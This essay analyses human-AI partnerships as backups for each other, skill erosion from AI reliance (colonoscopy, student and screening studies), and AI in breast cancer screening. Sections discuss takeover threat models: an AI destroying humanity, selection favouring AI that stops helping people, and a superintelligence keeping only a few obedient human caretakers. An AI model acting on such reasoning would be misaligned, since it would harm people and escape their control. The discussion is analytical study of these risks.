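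Fagan's definition compares partners working together with partners working separately, but it doesn't consider what happens when a partner has adapted to working together and then loses the other. Suppose κ is 10 for a researcher working separately and 15 for one working with an AI, and the AI gains as well. When the AI fails, one researcher goes back to 10. Another, who has thrown away the paper records, drops to 2. Both pairs are symbiotic by Fagan's definition, but only the first researcher is a useful backup for the AI.

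Fagan has a separate condition for robustness. After any disturbance up to a stated size, a system must be very likely to return to its earlier state, using only resources it can spare. That condition could cover the loss of a partner if the stated size were large enough. Symbiosis doesn't guarantee that a system meets the condition.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a model in which people and AI systems can settle into a stable balance if institutions govern the relationship. Without that governance, coupling can make the system more fragile. The stable balance is close to what Holling called engineering resilience, but the proof assumes that the same equations keep describing both partners. That assumption may fail if an outage removes one partner, or if long reliance on AI changes what people can do alone.

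#### Dependence as a deterrent

A commenter on the essay *Living with AGI* proposes making people and AI unable to survive without each other. People would keep control of some functions that the AI needs, so destroying humanity would also destroy the AI. This would deliberately create the arrangement in the last row of the table. It might deter an attack, but every accidental failure of one side would also make the other fail.

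With the rates used above, mutual dependence cuts the hybrid's life from 5,150 days to 50. Mutual dependence would be worthwhile only if it prevented attacks that would otherwise come at least once every 50 days or so. Nobody knows the real rates, but anyone proposing such a system needs to compare the attacks it would deter with the accidents it would spread.

#### When the AI stops needing people

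A deterrent based on dependence also stops working when the dependence ends. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and an AI bargaining over resources. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources only to keep their cooperation. If it could produce 90% as much without them, it would give up at most 10% of the resources. If people need 20% to be as well off as they were before AI, they can't get that share through trade alone.

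People might make up the difference if they could damage the AI when bargaining fails. In this example, they would need to be able to destroy more than 10% of the AI's maximum output. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable, but that is an assumption, not a result of the model. The conclusion doesn't follow if AI keeps needing human work, or if people's power to damage the AI grows as fast as its output.

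Some very unequal partners in biology stay together, such as cells and the mitochondria inside them. Mohseni replies that these partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

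Lo and Zhao find a similar limit when AI systems need people to restore them after a failure. In their model, a family of AI systems shares the same weights and infrastructure, so one shock can disable them all. If people preferentially restore systems that have helped them, being helpful works as insurance. Suppose a shock occurs in 2% of training cycles and helping people uses 10% of an AI's resources. If people never restore the wrong systems and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours AI that acts helpfully 20% of the time. Once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours AI that never helps.

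This is a better argument for symbiosis than mutual need alone, because it explains why a helpful AI would do better than an unhelpful one. In the same model, an AI that can't restore itself never drives the human population to zero, since it declines along with the people who repair it. Lo and Zhao point out that there is no record of the kind of failure they model. Outages don't test whether people would choose to restore a more helpful AI if the same company restarts the same AI a few hours later.

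### Would a very capable AI keep people as a backup?

An AI that could do everything people do might still benefit from a backup that doesn't fail when it does. This argument differs from the one based on mutual need, because in the takeover model a pair lasts longest when neither member depends on the other and either can keep the system running alone (k = 1).

People seem suited in some ways to take over when AI fails. A software flaw or a solar storm that disabled computers everywhere would leave most people physically unharmed. People can also heal and improvise, and they have already built computers once without AI. *Living with AGI* imagines an AI that keeps a small population of human caretakers for such emergencies, but presents this as a deliberately constrained scenario, not a forecast.

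The model shows how good a human backup would have to be to outperform a second AI. Two AIs that shared 5% of their failures and suffered no strain would last about 1,480 days. A human-AI pair that shared no failures would last longer than that only if k were below about 3.6. With k = 20, the pair would last 305 days, and the AI would do better with a second AI as its backup. Even if people share none of the AI's failures, they aren't a good enough backup if they can't keep its power stations and chip factories running.

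One reply to *Living with AGI* raises two objections. The first is that an AI might find sealed machine backups more dependable than people, whose societies can become unstable. The second is that if the AI made its caretakers completely obedient, they might lose the ability to improvise, which is what made them worth keeping.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make a more general case against human usefulness on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In "Will AI find us useful to keep around?", they respond to the claim that an AI would value human perspectives because they differ from its own. They argue that a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI minds, which could be far more diverse than people and use much less energy. In "Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution", they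 add that even an AI with a strange goal that ranked people highly would be unlikely to find them the best way to meet it.

The reply is about advice and usefulness in general, but it also applies to backups. In the model, designing more varied machines lowers β. If two AIs shared only 1% of their failures instead of 5%, they would last about 3,440 days, and a human-AI pair would have to keep k below about 1.5 to last longer.

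It is uncertain whether an AI could lower β that far. Today's models share many errors even across companies, and Knight and Leveson's programmers produced overlapping failures without talking to each other. But these developers were not mainly trying to make their systems fail differently. A superintelligence that set out to do so could vary the hardware, location and power supply as well as the software, and engineers already know how to shield equipment from many physical shocks.

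A backup can also be worth keeping even if it isn't the best one available. An AI with several machine backups could still gain from keeping people who would survive a shock that disabled all the machines. This is the strongest point in favour of the human-backup argument, and showing that people are less efficient than machines doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that another machine could protect against the same shocks using fewer resources than keeping people alive would take. That seems likely for shocks the AI can foresee, but less clear for those it can't.

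Even if the argument is correct, very few people would be protected. An AI that wanted a backup would need only enough of the world's eight billion people to restart its systems, and would have no reason to care whether they were happy. It would also have to leave them the tools, knowledge and freedom to run things without it, which are the same things they would need to resist it.

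## How reliance erodes skill, and when the loss becomes a collapse

When an AI fails, the researcher is a useful backup only if they can still find hazards alone. Long use of the AI may weaken that ability. To show that it has, a study must measure people's unaided work before they use the AI and again afterwards, and rule out other causes of the change. Poor unaided work afterwards is not enough evidence by itself, because people may never have learned the skill, or may still have it but try less hard.

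### Three colonoscopy studies

The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

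Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if an unusually good period gave way to an ordinary one. Even with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

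The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats another objection from critics, that this drop was not statistically significant. The objection is weak because the counts varied so much that a sample of this size could not rule out chance, even with a drop of 20%. The more important finding is that the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

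*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share of examinations with a finding | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
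|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced group was gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

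Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on some days when researchers measured their unaided work on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using AI, which would point to a change in attention more than a loss of skill. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to miss.

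*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Endoscopists at this hospital and at the Polish centres still did about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who use it every time.

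### Skills that people never acquire

Experiments with students give clearer results, but about learning new material rather than keeping existing skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment on mathematics practice with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than those without it, then scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. The comparison group shows that the AI caused the lower exam scores, most likely because the students learned less of the new material, not because they forgot what they already knew.

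Riva and colleagues call this never-skilling, to distinguish it from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they already had. They report the same pattern among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had used AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. In a laboratory, a researcher who trained before the AI arrived may remain a good backup for years, while one who joined afterwards may never become one.

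Some experiments show lower performance without showing eroded skill or a collapse. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people answered reading questions with or without an AI, and then everyone continued without one. Those who had just lost the AI solved 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more. A few minutes of help can't have erased their ability to read, so they probably gave up sooner or needed time to adjust.

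*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after it was gone. They also did less well alone than their results with the AI had suggested. A laboratory therefore can't use its staff's performance with the AI to judge how they would cope with an outage.

AI use can also leave people with more skill. Riva and colleagues describe customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was down. They also describe an experiment with 133 patent lawyers. After three months with AI, senior lawyers did better on an unaided task, while junior lawyers did no better or worse on average.

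The accounts closest to the laboratory's problem are the least controlled. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a radiotherapy department whose staff felt they were losing their ability to plan treatments by hand. One predicted that if the software went down for a week, "the ground will give way before we remember how to stand". Such testimony can reveal a problem nobody is measuring, but people can overestimate or underestimate their own skill.

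### A model in which dependence feeds on itself

Gradual loss would be manageable, because a laboratory could notice it and arrange more practice. Park, Kim and Han argue in *The enrichment paradox* that the loss can instead become a collapse. Their model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is people's skill, and D is the share of tasks that they delegate to the AI. The rates of change are

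dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, the positive term is learning, which depends on the learning rate α and the share of tasks that people still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning is slow for beginners, who have little skill to build on, and near mastery, where 1 − H is small. The relearning constant ε lets somebody with no skill start again. The negative term is forgetting, which has a rate β and speeds up when people delegate more.

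In the second equation, K is the AI's capability on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ is their sensitivity to the difference. The last term, with strength δ, is social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

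To find where the system can come to rest, rewrite the second equation as

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD].

Delegation stops changing if D is 0, if D is 1, or if the bracket is zero. If D is 0, the first equation leaves only learning, which stops at H = 1, the state of full skill. If D is 1, only forgetting remains, and it stops at H = 0, the state of full dependence.

Full skill and full dependence are both stable when K is below 1. Near full skill, a small amount of delegation has a growth rate of γ(K − 1), which is negative, so delegation dies out and people relearn what they had lost. Near full dependence, people's remaining skill fades at the rate β, and the share of tasks they still do themselves shrinks at the rate γK + δ.

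The third possibility is that the bracket is zero while learning exactly balances forgetting. Suppose that α and β are equal, ε is 0.01, γ is 1 and δ is 0.5. The two conditions become

H = K + 0.5D and (H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) = HD.

For an AI capability of 0.7, the solution is a skill of about 0.79 and delegation of about 0.18. Skill and delegation would stay there if undisturbed, but the balance is unstable. If people delegate slightly more, their skill falls, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate even more. If they delegate slightly less, the process reverses and they return to full skill. The boundary between recovery and collapse is a curve that passes through this tipping point.

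| AI capability | Skill at the tipping point | Delegation at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A better AI moves the tipping point closer to full skill, so a smaller shock is enough to cause a collapse. Suppose a busy month leaves a laboratory's staff with a skill of 0.85 and a habit of delegating 15% of inspections. If the AI's capability is 0.7, the staff are still clearly better than it, so they delegate less and recover. If its capability is 0.9, it is better than they are, so they delegate more, their skill falls, and they end up fully dependent on it.

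This is resilience in Holling's sense. Full skill is stable in both cases, but the second laboratory can absorb much less disturbance before it moves to a different state. At K = 1 the tipping point merges with full skill, and any delegation eventually leads to dependence.

### What the equations prove and what the simulations add

The two stable states, the tipping point and the effect of a better AI all follow from the equations, but the equations' assumptions about how people behave may not hold. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for decades, yet people still practise chess, because they don't choose what to delegate based on capability alone.

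The paper's best-known result is a critical AI capability, K, of about 0.85, the value at which final skill falls most steeply. Park, Kim and Han found it by simulating 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation, at values of K from 0.50 to 0.99. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, then dropped to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90.

The equations contain no such threshold below K = 1. The paper attributes the difference to random variation, which can push people across the boundary, but the outcome also depends on where people start. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. In the worked example above, people who start there recover fully when K is 0.7 and become dependent when it is 0.9. People who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks recover in both cases. A different starting population would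 have a different threshold, so 0.85 can't serve as a general safety limit for AI. The simulations also include a parameter that isn't in the published equations, "scope", for the range of tasks that AI can do.

Park, Kim and Han nevertheless compare the threshold with actual AI models by dividing each model's benchmark scores by human experts' scores. The ratio is 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. The paper doesn't show that this ratio is the K people respond to when they decide what to delegate.

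Their claim that collapse is irreversible is also too strong. The supplement says that if people with no skill lost the AI for good, they would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full skill. But learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the first equation with D = 0 and the paper's learning rate of 0.05 gives

ln(0.51 / 0.005) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 steps.

At the simulations' forgetting rate of 0.03, full delegation takes about as long to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.05. In the model, then, people stay stuck at low skill only while the AI is available. But a week-long outage is far too short for anybody to relearn the job.

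#### The fit to real data

The paper estimates the forgetting rate from studies in four fields, including the mathematics experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study. It calculates each rate from a single drop in performance. For example, a 17% drop over four sessions of mathematics gives −ln(0.83) / 4, or 0.047 per session. This calculation fits any drop perfectly, so it can't test the model. It also treats the mathematics students' lower scores as forgetting, although the students had probably never learned the material.

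A larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries on PISA, an international school assessment, between 2003 and 2022. With internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores using three fitted parameters. Scores fell more steeply in countries where more people used the internet. But schools and populations changed in many other ways over those two decades, and, as noted in the paper, the data can't establish a cause.

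This test uses only the skill equation, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a tipping point. With delegation fixed at any level between 0 and 1, that equation has exactly one stable level of skill. The second stable state appears only when people respond to losing skill by delegating more, and no data set in the paper tests that response. Park, Kim and Han say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold.

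### Human skill and the AI's training data

People's loss of skill might also make the AI worse. Models are trained on text and judgements that people produce, so if people become less capable, or publish more of what an AI wrote for them, later models may be trained on worse material. Both parts of the hybrid would then decline, and neither could make up for the other.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model this with three quantities: human cognitive capacity H, data quality Q and model capability M. People rely on AI to a degree u, between 0 and 1. With the paper's constants combined where possible, the version that it simulates is

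dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − guM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − huM + r₃.

People learn from the work they do themselves and lose capacity as they rely on AI. Human capacity improves the data, while AI-generated material contaminates it. The model improves with better data and gets worse when trained on AI-generated material. The last term in each line represents outside help, such as education or careful data selection.

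Wu and colleagues say that above a critical level of reliance, the healthy equilibrium loses its stability and the system moves to a degenerate one. Their equations don't allow this. Once u is fixed, every quantity is multiplied only by constants, so the system is linear and has a single equilibrium for any u above zero. Human capacity at that equilibrium is

H* = (a(1 − u) + r₁) / (bu).

The equilibrium is also always stable. After a disturbance, H returns to it at the rate bu. Q and M also return, because all the constants are positive and so both roots of their characteristic equation, x² + hux + egu = 0, have negative real parts.

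If a and b are 1 and there is no outside help, H* is 9 at 10% reliance, 4 at 20%, 1 at 50% and 0.25 at 80%. The decline is severe but smooth, and lowering reliance reverses it. The paper places its threshold where equilibrium data quality, Q*, falls most steeply. In these equations, Q* changes in proportion to changes in H*, and both always fall most steeply at the lowest level of reliance examined. The threshold therefore marks a steep part of a curve, and crossing it does not make collapse inevitable.

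The paper describes a closed loop from people to data to models and back to people, but neither Q nor M appears in the equation for H. So in its model, human decline harms the AI, but the AI's condition has no effect on people. To close the loop, reliance would have to depend on how good the AI is, as delegation does in the model of Park, Kim and Han. The revised model might have a tipping point, but someone would have to show that it does.

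The separate links have some support. For example, Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models trained on the output of earlier ones lost diversity. But their paper does not measure the whole system, and they call their model of it a conceptual framework.

### Practice without AI

The obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI. Park, Kim and Han simulated this with AI capability set at 0.9. Final skill was 0.16 with no required practice, 0.31 when people did 20% of tasks without AI, and 0.53 when they did 40%. The paper correctly reports that the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than no required practice, but 0.31 is still far below the simulated people's starting skill of 0.8 and below the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5.

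The skill equation shows what the right amount of practice depends on. Suppose people must do a share m of their tasks unaided and delegate the rest. If the relearning constant is very small, they keep a substantial level of skill only if

m > β / (α + β).

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final skill if forgetting is as fast as learning | Final skill if forgetting is a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|
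| 20% | Less than 1% | 61% |
| 40% | 2% | 85% |
| 60% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 75% | 98% |

One day a week without AI could thus be nearly useless or quite effective. At the simulations' rates, the minimum share of practice is 37.5%, and 20% would leave less than 1% of full skill. The simulated people may have kept more skill than this because the scope parameter limited what they could delegate, or because the simulation ended before their skill stopped falling. To set a quota, a laboratory has to measure how fast its own staff learn and forget, and these rates probably differ between common and rare hazards.

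The same simulations predict that people benefit when the AI breaks down. Final skill was 0.13 with a perfectly reliable AI and 0.35 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. The paper calls this antifragility, meaning that the system gains from disorder. But the calculation measures only skill, not what goes wrong while people with about a third of full skill do the job alone. Planned practice gives similar training, and the AI is available afterwards to catch mistakes.

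Practice can be worth the time it takes even if the AI is always available. Suppose a researcher who practises catches 80% of hazards unaided, and one who has come to rely on the AI catches 60%. The AI catches 70%, and its misses are unrelated to either researcher's.

| | Researcher relies on the AI | Researcher works alone one day in five |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught on days with AI | 88% | 94% |
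| Hazards caught on days without AI | 60% | 80% |
| Average if the AI never fails | 88% | 91.2% |

Performance is lower on the unaided days, but on the other four the researcher catches more of what the AI misses. The benefit depends on one unaided day in five being enough to keep the researcher at 80%. If it only kept them at 65%, the average would be 84.6%, and the laboratory would do better without the practice days unless outages were common.

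The researcher can get practice without switching the AI off by inspecting each case first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards. Every case then gives both practice and feedback, and the hybrid can still catch 94%, but this takes more of the researcher's time. The radiotherapy department found a less demanding version. Each week the staff tried to predict the software's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. However, predicting the AI's answer is a slightly different skill from finding the right one, and practicing it could teach people to repeat the AI's mistakes.

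Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it, in a letter about the Polish study titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that people who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. The Polish results give some reason to doubt that practice alone is enough, because the endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without AI and their detection rate still fell. If they lost skill, a quota of 20% of examinations without AI would hardly have prevented it, but if the cause was workload or a change in patients, the study provides no evidence about practice.

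### What would test the remedy and the tipping point

A good trial would randomly assign people to different amounts of unaided work for many months, and include a group that never used the AI. Everyone would take the same kind of unaided test before, during and after. Another test some weeks after the AI's removal would help distinguish lost skill, which takes practice to rebuild, from a lapse in attention that passes quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to the letters, described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

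Such a trial would need about 3,400 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 25.4%, and more if results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar. The Polish study had 795 examinations in one group and 648 in the other.

Testing for a tipping point requires a different design, in which people choose how much to delegate. Researchers would give the same AI to groups that differ in their initial skill and in how much they usually delegate. If the model of Park, Kim and Han is right, groups on one side of the boundary will return to full skill, while those on the other will gradually become dependent on the AI. If skill just declines with use of the AI, groups that delegate equally will end up at the same level wherever they started. A sharp fall in skill after a better AI arrives would not be enough to show a tipping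 point, because a steep but reversible decline looks the same until somebody tries to reverse it.

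## A complete argument worked through: AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides better data than almost any other use of AI because screening programmes follow women for years. Most cancers that every reader missed eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening, so researchers can count joint failures that would stay hidden in a laboratory study. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in routine screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

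### Double reading and where the AI fits

In most European programmes, two specialists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some British centres send only disagreements to arbitration, where other readers make the final decision. Other centres send every case that either reader flags. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 6% to 15%. In a block diagram, the two readers are in parallel and arbitration follows them in series, so the arbitrators can still dismiss a cancer that one reader noticed.

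An AI can replace the second reader or join the two people as a third. It can also sort mammograms by risk, so that two people read only the suspicious ones. Some programmes may also let the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself. In a Spanish trial described by the Institut national du cancer (2026), France's cancer agency, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%. It also removed the redundancy for low-risk mammograms, since no person read them and could catch a cancer that the AI missed.

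### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

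*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the trial's earlier results on detection and workload.

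| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings | 44.2% lower | – |

The increase in detection is well established, with a ratio between the groups of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

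The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, which Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference may be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding extra cancers raises sensitivity even if none of them would have become interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 76 more, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused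 harm, which is called overdiagnosis. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI's baseline is two radiologists working without AI, which is more demanding than the single unaided person used in many studies of hybrids. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. It also had no group with a single unaided radiologist.

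Its gain in detection is also larger than usual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found that AI-supported reading detected almost exactly as many cancers as double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Most of those studies were not randomised trials, and they used AI in different ways.

### Comparisons that include the AI alone

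Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues compared one radiologist, two radiologists, the AI alone, and one radiologist with AI on the same 42,236 examinations, as Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*. The AI was Transpara, which MASAI also used. In Britain, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied a Google AI on 45,602 past examinations from two centres. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same AI's sensitivity when used alone at those centres.

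| Who decides | Van Winkel: sensitivity | Van Winkel: specificity | British centres: sensitivity | British centres: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 46.9% | 97.7% | – | – |
| AI alone | 48.6% | 97.8% | 61% | 93.0% |
| Two people, after consensus or arbitration | 51.7% | 97.7% | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| One person and the AI, before arbitration | 60.2% | 95.8% | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| One person and the AI, after arbitration | – | – | 49.2% | 96.8% |

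Sensitivity is lower in these two studies than in MASAI because they also count cancers found at later screenings, many of which may have been invisible at first.

Van Winkel's figures fit an "either" rule, under which a cancer counts as detected if the radiologist or the AI finds it. On that assumption, the radiologist and the AI both missed the same 39.8% of cancers. The radiologist missed 53.1% overall and the AI missed 51.4%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed only 27.3%. The error correlation is therefore about 0.5, and the radiologist missed 77% of the cancers that the AI missed. Cancers that nobody could have seen probably explain much of this overlap.

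The radiologist and the AI still each caught cancers that the other missed. Only the radiologist caught 11.6% of all the cancers, and only the AI caught another 13.3%. Adding the AI to one radiologist therefore raised sensitivity by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for adding a second radiologist. It also raised false positives from 2.3% to 4.2% of women without cancer, while adding the second radiologist left them unchanged. Part of the difference comes from consensus decisions, which removed some of the two radiologists' alarms but not the AI's.

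ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial whose design is described in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, compared the arrangements during live screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a consensus conference reviewed the examinations that the AI flagged, even if neither radiologist had selected them, so "AI alone" did not mean that the AI decided on recalls.

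### What arbitration kept and what it discarded

Warren and colleagues asked 22 British readers to arbitrate the cases, following each centre's normal procedure. Before arbitration, replacing the second reader with the AI seemed to allow much earlier diagnosis. One person and the AI flagged 34.0% of the cancers that would otherwise have been found three years later, compared with 12.8% for two people. After arbitration, the figures were 8.1% for one person and the AI and 5.5% for two people.

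Simulations that stop before arbitration can therefore overestimate the benefit of AI. Kelly and colleagues estimated that using the AI as second reader at five screening services would raise detection by 17.7%. In the study with real arbitration, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The arbitrating readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and on 2,307 who did not. They were right to overrule it 96% of the time, which would easily satisfy the condition in the theorem on corrections if every decision counted equally. But they avoided only about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they dismissed. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall.

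Recalling all 93 women might not have led to 93 earlier diagnoses. Experts could check the location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. The readers could also compare a woman's new mammogram with her old ones, which the AI didn't analyse. If nothing had changed, they had a reason to dismiss the AI's warning.

The British figures don't show whether the hybrid was better than the AI alone. The AI alone would have flagged about 85 more of the 723 cancers than the hybrid did after arbitration, but it would have flagged about 1,700 more women without cancer, or 20 for each extra cancer. In van Winkel's study, by contrast, the hybrid found more cancers than the AI alone but had almost twice as many false positives.

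To compare the hybrid fairly with the AI alone, researchers would adjust the AI's threshold, the score above which it flags a mammogram, until its false-positive rate matched the hybrid's. If the hybrid then found more cancers, the improvement would have come from the radiologists rather than the choice of threshold. Neither set of figures includes that test, so they don't show that the hybrid outperforms the AI alone.

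### Earlier British studies of computer-aided detection

In the 2000s, British researchers including Strigini studied computer-aided detection (CAD), the older programs that mark suspicious spots on a mammogram. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD.

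The standard analysis had found no overall effect, but the researchers found both gains and losses when they separated readers by ability and cancers by difficulty. For the 44 readers who were less skilled at telling cancers from normal tissue, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on 15 difficult ones. That is roughly 32 extra detections and 13 extra misses. The size of the loss is very uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and the estimate is based on only 90 readings.

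In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues also examined what happens when CAD fails to mark a cancer. "We found that the computer was biasing people's decisions," Eugenio Alberdi said later, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. A reader who expects the program to mark cancers may take the absence of a mark as a sign that an area is free of cancer.

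It is tempting to attribute MASAI's better results to better software. Modern AI does raise fewer false alarms. Warren and colleagues found 0.12 false marks per case with Google's AI, compared with 1.59 for CAD in an earlier British study. But several other things changed too:

- MASAI's software decided which mammograms got a second reader. That could have improved detection even if its marks had no effect on the radiologists.
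- The CAD study gave readers a test set, while MASAI took place in ordinary screening, where cancers are rare and every decision affects a patient.
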